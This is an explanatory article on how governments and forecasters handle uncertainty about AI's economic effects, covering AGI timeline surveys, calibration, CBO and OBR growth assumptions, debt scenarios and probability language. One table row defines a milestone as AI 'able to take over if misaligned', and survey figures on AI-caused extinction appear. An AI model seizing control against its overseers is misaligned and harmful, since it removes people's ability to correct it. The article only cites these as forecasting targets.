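# How policy and institutions represent uncertainty about transformative technological change

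## What it means for a policy to fit the uncertainty

Governments, budget offices, regulators and companies often have to act on a technology before anyone can say how fast it will develop or how it will affect the economy. They use a few tools to do this: a single-number projection, a word such as "likely", a scenario, a ranked list of threats, a duty that applies once a measurement reaches a set level, or a date for reviewing a law. Each turns partial ignorance into something an official can put in a budget or statute, but loses some information. The difficulty is greatest with transformative technological change, which alters growth, work or security as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current candidate.

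A finance ministry drawing up a ten-year budget has to assume some rate of economic growth, which includes an assumption, made openly or by omission, about how much AI adds to it. If its economists can defend anything from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year (illustrative figures), then after ten years the economy could be anywhere from about 1% to about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. Tax receipts rise and fall roughly with the size of the economy, so this assumption can determine whether a tax cut or a pension promise looks affordable.

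Three questions about that budget are easy to run together:

- Did the ministry state its uncertainty, or did it print one growth rate and stop there?
- Was the statement calibrated? If the ministry gives ranges that should contain the truth eight times in ten, do they?
- Did the decision use the statement? Can anyone show what the tax plan would have been under a different range?

A policy fits the uncertainty only when all three answers are good, and in practice some can be good while others are bad. A ministry can publish a careful range and then spend as though the middle of it were certain. It can publish a single number and quietly hold a reserve, so its decision allows for uncertainty that readers of the budget cannot see. Or it can publish and faithfully plan around a range that is far too narrow.

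### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists use *risk* for cases where people know the probabilities or can measure them, as with dice, car accidents or the lifespans of a million policyholders. The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that many business decisions fall outside this class because each situation is too unlike earlier ones to yield a frequency. Under what is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, a decision-maker may be able to list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. *Deep uncertainty* is a wider term for cases where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The ministry's advisers may disagree on all three: whether AI raises growth by automating existing work or by speeding up research, how likely each growth rate is, and whether a richer country with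 fewer jobs would be a better one.

An old objection to Knight is that anyone who has to choose has a probability, because preferring one bet to another reveals odds. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage built theories of probability on that fact. The objection is partly right, since AI researchers do give probabilities when asked, but those numbers can rest on very little. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues and asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, the median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, with a 2024 mean of 18.3%. The median doubled in a year in which nobody had observed such an event, and shifts that large distinguish these estimates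 from ordinary risk.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove right. Claims given 70% should come true about 70% of the time. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a common way to score probabilities in 1950, now called the Brier score. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

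If an official says "90%" ten times and is right six times, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each hit and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each miss. The mean is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the official would have scored by saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 between 0.33 and 0.24 comes entirely from overconfidence and equals the square of the gap between 90% and 60%.

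The remaining 0.24 comes from failing to distinguish the claims that will come true from those that won't. An official who gives every claim a 60% probability, and sees 60% of them come true, is perfectly calibrated but makes no such distinction. Calibration is therefore a minimum standard, and a useful forecaster also gives probabilities well above or below the average when the evidence allows it.

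Ten claims is a small sample, but in this example it is enough to raise suspicion. If the claims were independent and each really had a 90% chance of being right, six or fewer of the ten would be right only about once in eighty tries. But if an official gives 60% to a single unrepeatable event, the score will be 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and neither result shows whether events this official rates at 60% happen about 60% of the time.

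### Why transformative change is hard to forecast

Most forecasts about transformative technology are in that position. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods people use to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They wrote it for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and disclose that large language models did the primary drafting while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The review synthesises other people's work, and its arguments are more useful than its figures, some of which newer surveys have superseded.

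Forecasters have few comparable cases, and their forecasts depend largely on which ones they choose. Sarma and colleagues note that sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to appear after American factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A forecaster could use the first case to predict slow change or the second to predict fast change. Steady trends are also an imperfect guide to particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

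Forecasts also differ in what they count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, and they separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products and from measurable effects on society. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The review's own definitions are inconsistent. Its summary defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines outperforming people at every task, while its chapter on definitions describes systems that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is small, but better trend data would not settle that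 kind of disagreement.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a schedule that the semiconductor industry planned around. A forecast of rapid AI progress can attract investment that speeds up progress, while a forecast of disaster can prompt safeguards that prevent the disaster and make the forecast look wrong. Both effects make forecasts harder to score, because the outcome no longer shows whether the forecaster was right about the world as it stood before the forecast.

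Finally, AGI is a one-time event, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting machine-learning researchers' knowledge of the field against professional forecasters' skill at forecasting.

Forecasts about the near future can be checked sooner, which gives some feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR posted a result of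 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low. It is weak evidence about their views of 2050, since skill on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

### What experts expect from AI

The same panel gave dates for AGI under a demanding definition. In September 2026, AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, which respondents had answered in December 2024. It invited 19,874 researchers, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its forecasts in April 2026 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.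 The philosopher Toby Ord set out his own distribution and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (2026).

| Who | What has to happen | Central date | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 | Only if it happens before 2100 (80% likely); 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
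| Same panel, superforecasters | Same | 2047 | Same condition, also 80% likely |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Answers from December 2024 |
| Same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Same |
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | mid-2028 | Late 2029 in his previous forecast |
| Brendan Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035; progress as fast as is technically feasible |
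| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |

Because the top row is conditional, someone who held the panel's median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach even odds only some years later. The natural summary of that row, "Experts expect AGI by 2050", is therefore wrong. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what will be true. Critics pointed out that the Institute had blurred this distinction in its earlier results, and it revised both the report and the post *Introducing LEAP*, as a comment on that post records.

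The two AI Impacts rows are odder. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated, yet the two dates, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart. (The RAND review gives the older answers, 2047 and 2116, from the 2023 round.) AI Impacts does not claim to know why, but thinks definitions and wording explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment, but the question, as Portfolio reports it, asks when occupations *can* be automated. A government that planned around either date would be making its plan depend on how the question was worded. The sample probably also contains too few researchers from frontier AI companies, the firms building the most capable general-purpose models, because those firms now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

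The simplest AI Futures model bases its forecast on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and from August 2026 that leads to May 2028. METR measured a present uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and thinks its method understates the true value. Starting from 1.2, with the other inputs unchanged, gives May 2029. Anthropic's staff, in an internal survey, put present uplift at about 4, which gives September 2027. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the forecast by twenty months, even with the same doubling time and milestone.

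The August update also clarified that the forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. Earlier updates had left this vague, and some of the forecasters had assumed it all along while the group's supplementary material implied the opposite. Halstead then manually lowered the model's output for the period up to January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". Making an adjustment was sensible, but he could not have determined from data whether ten points was the right amount.

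Forecasters also tend to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named individuals. Only one of them moved to an earlier date across 2025, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Sarma and colleagues rate the long-run shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular year as a poor one. Their doubt about particular years seems safer than their confidence in the shift, since they also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives and can err in the same direction.

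### From a wide range to a decision

A minister who accepts that the range is wide may wrongly conclude that the evidence permits whatever they already wanted to do. Forethought's essay names two versions of this mistake. One is to choose a favourite date because experts find it credible, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Kokotajlo's distribution, divided by American presidential terms, puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability. The other mistake is to wait for the experts to agree, which Ord thinks they won't do until it is too late for anything except blunt measures.

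Ord's second point is probably too strong as a general rule. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should follow what systems can do, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely deployed, while policy on jobs can respond to effects that show up in the labour market. Waiting does less harm in some fields than in others. They also point out that an official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecasts and still choose differently, because they weigh harms and benefits differently. And a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether any available action would change it.

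A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L pays on average when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Suppose experts' estimates of that probability range from 5% to 50%. A safeguard that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 breaks even at 1%, so it is worth buying whichever expert is right. If the safeguard prevents a loss of only 1.5, it breaks even at 67% and isn't worth buying on any expert's estimate. The disagreement matters if the safeguard prevents a loss of 5, because the break-even probability is then 20%, which is inside the range. In that case the minister needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing without agreed probabilities.

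## Single-number forecasts in government budgets

Legislatures already have a practical way to handle disputed probabilities, which is to have an official forecaster pick one path for the economy, near the middle of what it thinks likely. Everyone then costs their proposals against that path. In the United States, the forecaster is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of Congress. In Britain, it is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an official but independent body set up in 2010. Both have had to decide how much AI will add to economic growth.

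### How a technology becomes a budget figure

A forecaster who wants to put AI into a budget usually starts from an equation that splits economic growth into its sources:

growth in output = TFP growth + a × (growth in capital) + (1 − a) × (growth in labour)

Here a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in textbook examples. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left after the forecaster accounts for extra machines and hours of work. Nobody observes it directly. It includes the effects of better software, better management and measurement error, along with most of the gains economists expect from AI.

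*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) February 2026 projections have AI adding 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth over the coming decade. The figure applies to the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on total output is about 0.075 points a year, or 0.75% after ten years. More productive firms also invest more, which brings the total effect close to the 1% increase in the size of the economy by 2036 that Fortune (2026) took from CBO's forecast.

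The TFP assumption then feeds into the estimate of potential output, the amount the economy could produce with labour and capital employed at their maximum sustainable rates. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, CBO director Swagel (2026) projected that potential output would grow by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. Labour force growth accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that, and growth in output per worker accounts for the other 1.4. So the forecast depends mostly on productivity, which has grown erratically. CBO's figures show it growing by 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 0.7% a year from 1974 to 1981, a drop of 1.7 points, or seventeen times the size of the AI assumption.

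Potential output determines most of the tax base. CBO projects revenue of $8.3 trillion in 2036, or 17.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), which implies a GDP of about $46.6 trillion. The assumed 1% gain from AI is therefore about $466 billion, which would yield about $83 billion in tax at the same ratio of revenue to GDP. That is less than 3% of the $3.1 trillion deficit projected for that year, before any effect on spending or interest.

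The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires CBO to produce a baseline projection, the path the budget would take "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged" (CBO 2026). When a member of Congress proposes a bill, CBO estimates how far it would move spending and revenue from the baseline, and that difference is the bill's official cost. In a conventional estimate, CBO assumes that the bill would not change total output.

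A tax cut worth 1% of GDP would cost about $466 billion in 2036 on CBO's baseline, and about $461 billion if AI added nothing to GDP. The AI assumption therefore hardly changes the cost of the tax cut. It matters more for the size of the deficit that the cut would add to, and for whether legislators think they can afford the cut.

### What CBO publishes about its uncertainty

In its January forecast, CBO (2026) wrote that it aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law" and called its projections "highly uncertain". CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026, after inflation. The two-thirds range for average annual growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, not adjusted for inflation, is 2.7% to 5.1%. After twelve years, the economy would be 32%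 larger at the top of that range than at the bottom.

A 1% contribution from AI is small compared with that. But the range covers every cause, including inflation, so a reader can't tell how much of the spread CBO attributes to AI.

CBO's sensitivity cases are narrower. In an April report, CBO (2026) estimates how four less favourable sets of economic conditions, taken one at a time, would affect the budget. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027 to 2036, against a projected total of $24.4 trillion, so the largest increase is only 1.6% of the total. In an earlier edition, CBO (2024) included a case with productivity growth 0.1 percentage points a year below the baseline. Applied to the 2026 baseline, a case of that size would roughly show what happens to the budget if AI adds nothing to productivity growth, but very little about what happens if AI adds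 one point a year, or three.

CBO has gone further for longer horizons. A 2025 report on alternative scenarios includes one in which TFP grows half a percentage point faster than in the baseline, and Dynan and her co-authors built their estimates on it. CBO's director has also answered questions from members of Congress about what could make deficits smaller than projected, in a post listed on CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* page. A more recent correction on the same page adds $0.9 trillion to projected deficits over 2027 to 2036 to account for changes in trade policy up to 31 July 2026. That is more than twice the worst of the April cases, although a current-law baseline isn't supposed to anticipate policy changes.

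### Why the middle can mislead

"The middle of the range" could mean the median, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, or the mean, which weights every outcome by its probability. The two are nearly equal when the possible outcomes are roughly symmetrical. They can differ in forecasts for AI, which are lopsided because AI could add very little to growth or an enormous amount.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year to economic growth, a 15% chance that it adds 0.5 and a 5% chance that it adds 3.0. (These numbers are invented.) The median is 0.1. The mean is

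0.80 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.305

or about three times as much, and half of it comes from the outcome with a 5% probability. Compounding widens the gap. After thirty years the median outcome is an economy 3% larger than it would have been without AI, while the probability-weighted average is 12% larger. A two-thirds range wouldn't alert anyone either, since a range containing nothing except 0.1 already covers 80% of the probability.

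The mean of about 0.3 has two problems as a published forecast. AI doesn't add 0.3 points in any of the example's cases, so a budget built on the mean would be wrong in all of them. The mean also depends on the probability of the extreme case, which is the hardest to estimate. Raising that probability from 5% to 10%, and lowering the probability of the most likely case by the same amount, raises the mean from 0.31 to 0.45. Cutting it to 1% instead lowers the mean to 0.19. The median is 0.1 in all three versions.

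That stability is useful. Switching CBO's 2036 baseline from the median to the mean of this example would add roughly $190 billion of revenue to that year, and four times out of five the money wouldn't arrive. Politicians who wanted to spend more would also have a strong incentive to argue that the small probability is higher. The median is a sensible basis for a budget, but it doesn't show the 5% case, so somebody still has to ask what the government would do if that happened.

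### Four scenarios for American debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider a less extreme set of futures in a July 2026 paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Elmendorf directed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) from 2009 to 2015. The paper starts from CBO's thirty-year projections and adds AI effects beyond the 0.1 percentage points CBO already includes. CBO projects that total factor productivity will grow by an average of 1.1% a year and that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

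| Scenario | Added TFP growth | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points a year | None | The top fifth of earners | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| Displacement and new jobs | 0.5 points a year | Unemployment 1 point higher, labour force participation 1 point lower | The top fifth | 16% higher | About 49 points lower, with no separate estimate |
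| Capital wins | 1 point a year | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% higher | 49 points lower |

With shared gains, debt reaches about 136% of GDP instead of 175%, so faster growth cancels roughly half of the projected rise. The source of this 39-point reduction makes it less encouraging for a finance minister than it first appears.

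Higher tax revenue relative to GDP accounts for 2 of them. Another 7 come from the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The remaining 30 come from government spending that fails to keep up with the economy, and it fails to keep up largely because of rules and conventions built into the projection:

- Social Security, the public pension, sets a new retiree's benefit according to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. When wages grow faster, people who have already retired fall further behind workers.
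- CBO's alternative scenarios hold spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, unchanged for the first ten years, however fast the economy grows.
- CBO assumes that growth has no effect on health-insurance subsidies or on several smaller benefits, including food assistance and veterans' benefits.
- Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which covers defence, research and transport, doesn't respond to faster growth at all in CBO's scenarios.

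Dynan and colleagues found the last of these hard to believe and replaced it. In their version, discretionary spending grows with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP. It still falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056, compared with 4.0% under CBO's method.

The forecast that faster growth would improve the debt by 39 points assumes that Congress would let most public programmes shrink relative to the rest of the economy for thirty years. Past Congresses have behaved differently. Relative to GDP, federal revenue, nondefence discretionary spending, and spending on benefits outside Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend over the past six decades, and defence spending has shown none over the past three. If future Congresses also let spending grow with the economy, much of the 30-point saving will never appear, which is why the paper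 calls the improvement "at least partly illusory".

Interest rates are another weak point. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise them by about as much as it raises TFP growth. If rates didn't change, debt would end up a further 12 percentage points of GDP lower. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has drawn the opposite conclusion, making an AI productivity boost central to its demands for lower rates. CBO and the administration therefore disagree about the direction of an effect worth considerably more than all the extra tax revenue in the shared-gains scenario.

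In the other scenarios, the budget looks better when the gains go to the rich. The top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households, so the Treasury collects more from the same growth. Debt falls by 49 points of GDP instead of 39, but that figure doesn't reflect that four-fifths of the population got no share of the extra income.

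In the displacement scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work or out of the labour force at any one time, while competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Yet the debt figure barely changes, because the authors assume that other workers make up the lost labour by working more hours or becoming more skilled. They acknowledge that the debt would fall by less without this offset.

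AI adds twice as much to growth when capital wins as it does with unequal gains, but debt falls by the same 49 points of GDP because the government taxes capital more lightly than labour. The size of the fall depends on several rough judgements. The estimate averages a 10% tax rate on new investment and a 28% rate on existing assets and unusually high profits to get 19%, then cuts that to 15% for tax evasion. If the extra income instead went to both capital and labour in the top fifth and was all taxed at 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points, to a smaller share of GDP than today. If the fall in debt varies linearly with the tax rate, the evasion adjustment alone reduces it by about 17 points.

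The authors are open about all of this and present the scenarios as illustrations. They decline to assign probabilities, a task that "seems to us exceedingly difficult". They ask which taxes and benefits each future would call for, which doesn't require knowing how likely it is. As a result, readers can't derive an expected level of debt from the paper. Weighting the four scenarios equally would give a fall of 46.5 points, but that average would be meaningless because the paper leaves out the possibility that AI has little effect. It also leaves out extra growth of more than one point a year, where the largest surprises would be.

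### The British record

The OBR has shown its uncertainty more prominently than most forecasters. Since its first forecast in 2010, it has published fan charts, which show bands of stated probability widening around a central line, along with alternative scenarios and sensitivity tests. Its latest long-term report, *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), consists of fifty-year scenarios that the OBR asks readers not to treat as forecasts. The Treasury has to respond to these reports.

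The OBR's central forecast for productivity has nevertheless been repeatedly too high. The OBR first expected growth to return to roughly its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) recounts how repeated disappointments forced the OBR to revise its forecast, mostly downwards. The largest cut came in November 2017, when it lowered growth in the final year of the forecast by 0.6 percentage points and began to put more weight on what had happened since the crisis. It cut another 0.1 points in March 2020. By November 2025, it expected trend productivity growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to only 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

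The forecast errors fell mostly on one side of the central line, when they should have fallen on both if the line ran through the middle of the likely outcomes. The errors weren't independent, since a single wrong belief about the return of normal growth can spoil many forecasts in a row, so a long run of misses is weaker evidence of bad method than it looks. The misses are still a warning about fan charts, because the bands sit around the central forecast and are misplaced when it is. British fiscal rules add to the problem by testing whether the government meets its targets on the central forecast, so a chancellor can pass with a barely better than even chance of meeting them.

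The OBR set out its views on AI in the same month as the November 2025 cut. Its *Forecasting productivity* (2025), Briefing Paper No. 9, gives a central forecast and alternative scenarios. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported the OBR's view that AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade, though this was highly uncertain. That is nearly as large as all the growth it forecast for 2030. The 0.8 is the most the OBR thinks possible, while CBO's 0.1 is part of its central projection, so the gap between them doesn't mean the OBR expects AI to have eight times the effect that CBO does.

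Beyond 2030 the OBR is more optimistic about productivity in general, and its baseline for the next fifty years assumes average growth of 1.4% a year. Growth at that rate rather than 1.0% would make output per worker about 22% higher by the end of the period. The hoped-for recovery in productivity has not come in fifteen years, so this assumption most needs a lower alternative beside it.

Technology also affects the British projections in ways that a productivity figure doesn't capture. In its baseline, the OBR projects that health spending will rise from 8% of GDP in 2030-31 to 13% in 2075-76, partly because it assumes that productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. If technology removed that gap, spending would reach only about 9%. The July 2026 report also includes a box on how AI could affect tax receipts by changing labour's share of national income. Income tax and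 national insurance contributions, which workers and employers pay largely on earnings, bring in 18½% of GDP in the baseline. To illustrate with invented figures, if 5% of GDP moved from wages taxed at 35% to profits taxed at 25%, the Treasury would lose 0.5% of GDP a year even if the economy did not shrink.

The OBR also differs from CBO in generally assuming that each kind of tax and spending keeps its share of GDP, apart from the effects of ageing and a few other pressures. A British version of the shared-gains scenario would therefore show much less of the saving that makes up 30 of the 39 points in the American one. Two countries could get the same boost from the same technology, and one would report a far healthier budget because its forecasters made a different assumption about spending such as pensions and road repairs.

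### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career objecting to exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. He calls the habit *incredible certitude*, and in "Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude" (2011) he sorted it into six practices. Budget forecasting offers examples, some real and some imagined, of each:

- *Conventional certitude*: people accept a prediction as accurate because of who made it. Manski's own example is a CBO cost estimate.
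- *Duelling certitudes*: rival analysts make exact predictions that contradict each other. AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8% annual growth through 2036 with the Trump administration's 3.0%. After ten years the administration's economy would be 12% larger than CBO's.
- *Conflating science and advocacy*: an analyst picks assumptions to reach a conclusion chosen beforehand, as a finance ministry would if it worked back from a tax cut to the growth rate that paid for it.
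- *Wishful extrapolation*: an analyst carries a finding into conditions where nobody has shown that it holds, for example by applying the time that AI saves on one office task to the whole economy.
- *Illogical certitude*: the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Turning a forecast that depends on AGI arriving before 2100 into "experts expect AGI by 2050" is a mistake of this kind.
- *Media overreach*: a journalist makes a result sound firmer than it is. A headline announcing that AI "will add 0.8 points" to British growth would do it.

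The CBO estimate that Manski had in mind concerned the 2010 health-care reform. In March of that year, CBO, then under Elmendorf, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over 2010 to 2019. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, removed what he regarded as budgetary gimmicks and wrote in the *New York Times* that the legislation would increase deficits by $562 billion. Both estimates were single numbers without a range, and they differed by $700 billion.

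In a later paper, "The Lure of Incredible Certitude" (2020), Manski discussed the reasons people give for producing single-number forecasts. Officials believe that politicians want a single answer. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly told an economist who offered him a range that "ranges are for cattle". Some people think the public can't cope with uncertainty. Researchers get more attention for a strong finding than for a wide interval. A group that has to reach a decision may also find it easier to argue from a shared number, even a doubtful one.

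Manski accepts that the last of these may hold in some limited settings. He rejects the general case, because people choose careers and buy houses without knowing how things will turn out, and the Bank of England has published fan charts for inflation since the 1990s without bewildering its readers. He has suggested that CBO give a range with each estimate, or separate estimates under different assumptions. A decision-maker who sees only one number also loses the reason to diversify, or to pay for better information. (Manski's rules for choosing when probabilities are unavailable are a separate part of his work.)

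His criticism applies only partly to CBO's treatment of AI. CBO publishes ranges for its projections of the whole economy and says openly that they are uncertain. The criticism does apply to the next step, when CBO calculates the cost of each bill from the central projection alone.

### The case for a common baseline

Budget offices can defend that step because a common baseline prevents parties from making their tax cuts look cheaper by choosing more optimistic growth forecasts. Even when the baseline is wrong, it allows Congress to compare rival bills fairly well, because many of its errors affect them equally. Suppose one tax cut is worth 1% of GDP and another 0.8%. On CBO's baseline, they would cost about $466 billion and $373 billion in 2036. If the economy turns out 10% larger, they would cost about $513 billion and $410 billion, so both estimates would be too low, but the second tax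 cut would still be cheaper.

The defence fails for bills whose cost depends on the technology. For example, legislators might have to choose between a fixed retraining grant that costs $20 billion a year and a wage-insurance scheme that tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse jobs. If AI displaced few people, the insurance would cost $10 billion, half as much as the grant. If it displaced 3 million, the insurance would cost $60 billion, three times as much as the grant, though it would also help far more people. A single baseline would show legislators only one of these comparisons.

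Two bills are comparable when CBO costs them under the same assumptions, and it could do that under more than one set. It might estimate the cost of both bills on the central baseline and again in a future with rapid AI growth and large job losses, without assigning a probability to either future. Congress needs one figure to enforce its budget rules, and it could continue to use the central estimate. CBO writes hundreds of cost estimates a year, so costing every bill twice would be a heavy burden, but few of those bills depend much on AI. CBO could limit the second estimate to the ones that do, such as changes to unemployment benefits, retraining programmes and the taxation of capital.

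## Probability words, ranges and the calibration of officials

Budget offices have to publish a number because legislatures need one to cost bills. Most other official assessments use sentences such as "an attack is likely", and the reader has to work out how probable the writer thinks the event is. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this for decades, because they seldom have the data for a statistical estimate and their readers make decisions about war.

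### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a senior State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

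Kent and his colleague Max Foster made a table matching words to odds. Their first draft had eleven grades, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five. They wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". They expected that the word, used sparingly and without such modifiers, would prompt readers to make contingency plans.

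Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent conceded the point about readers and gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate. He had also found a problem in his own scheme, because a 30% chance of something important deserves attention but "unlikely" makes it sound safe to ignore. At about the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

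Official rules came much later. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the invasion, was one of the estimates that used terms for confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly.

### The American, British and climate scales

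American intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

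| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom (approximate) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| – | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
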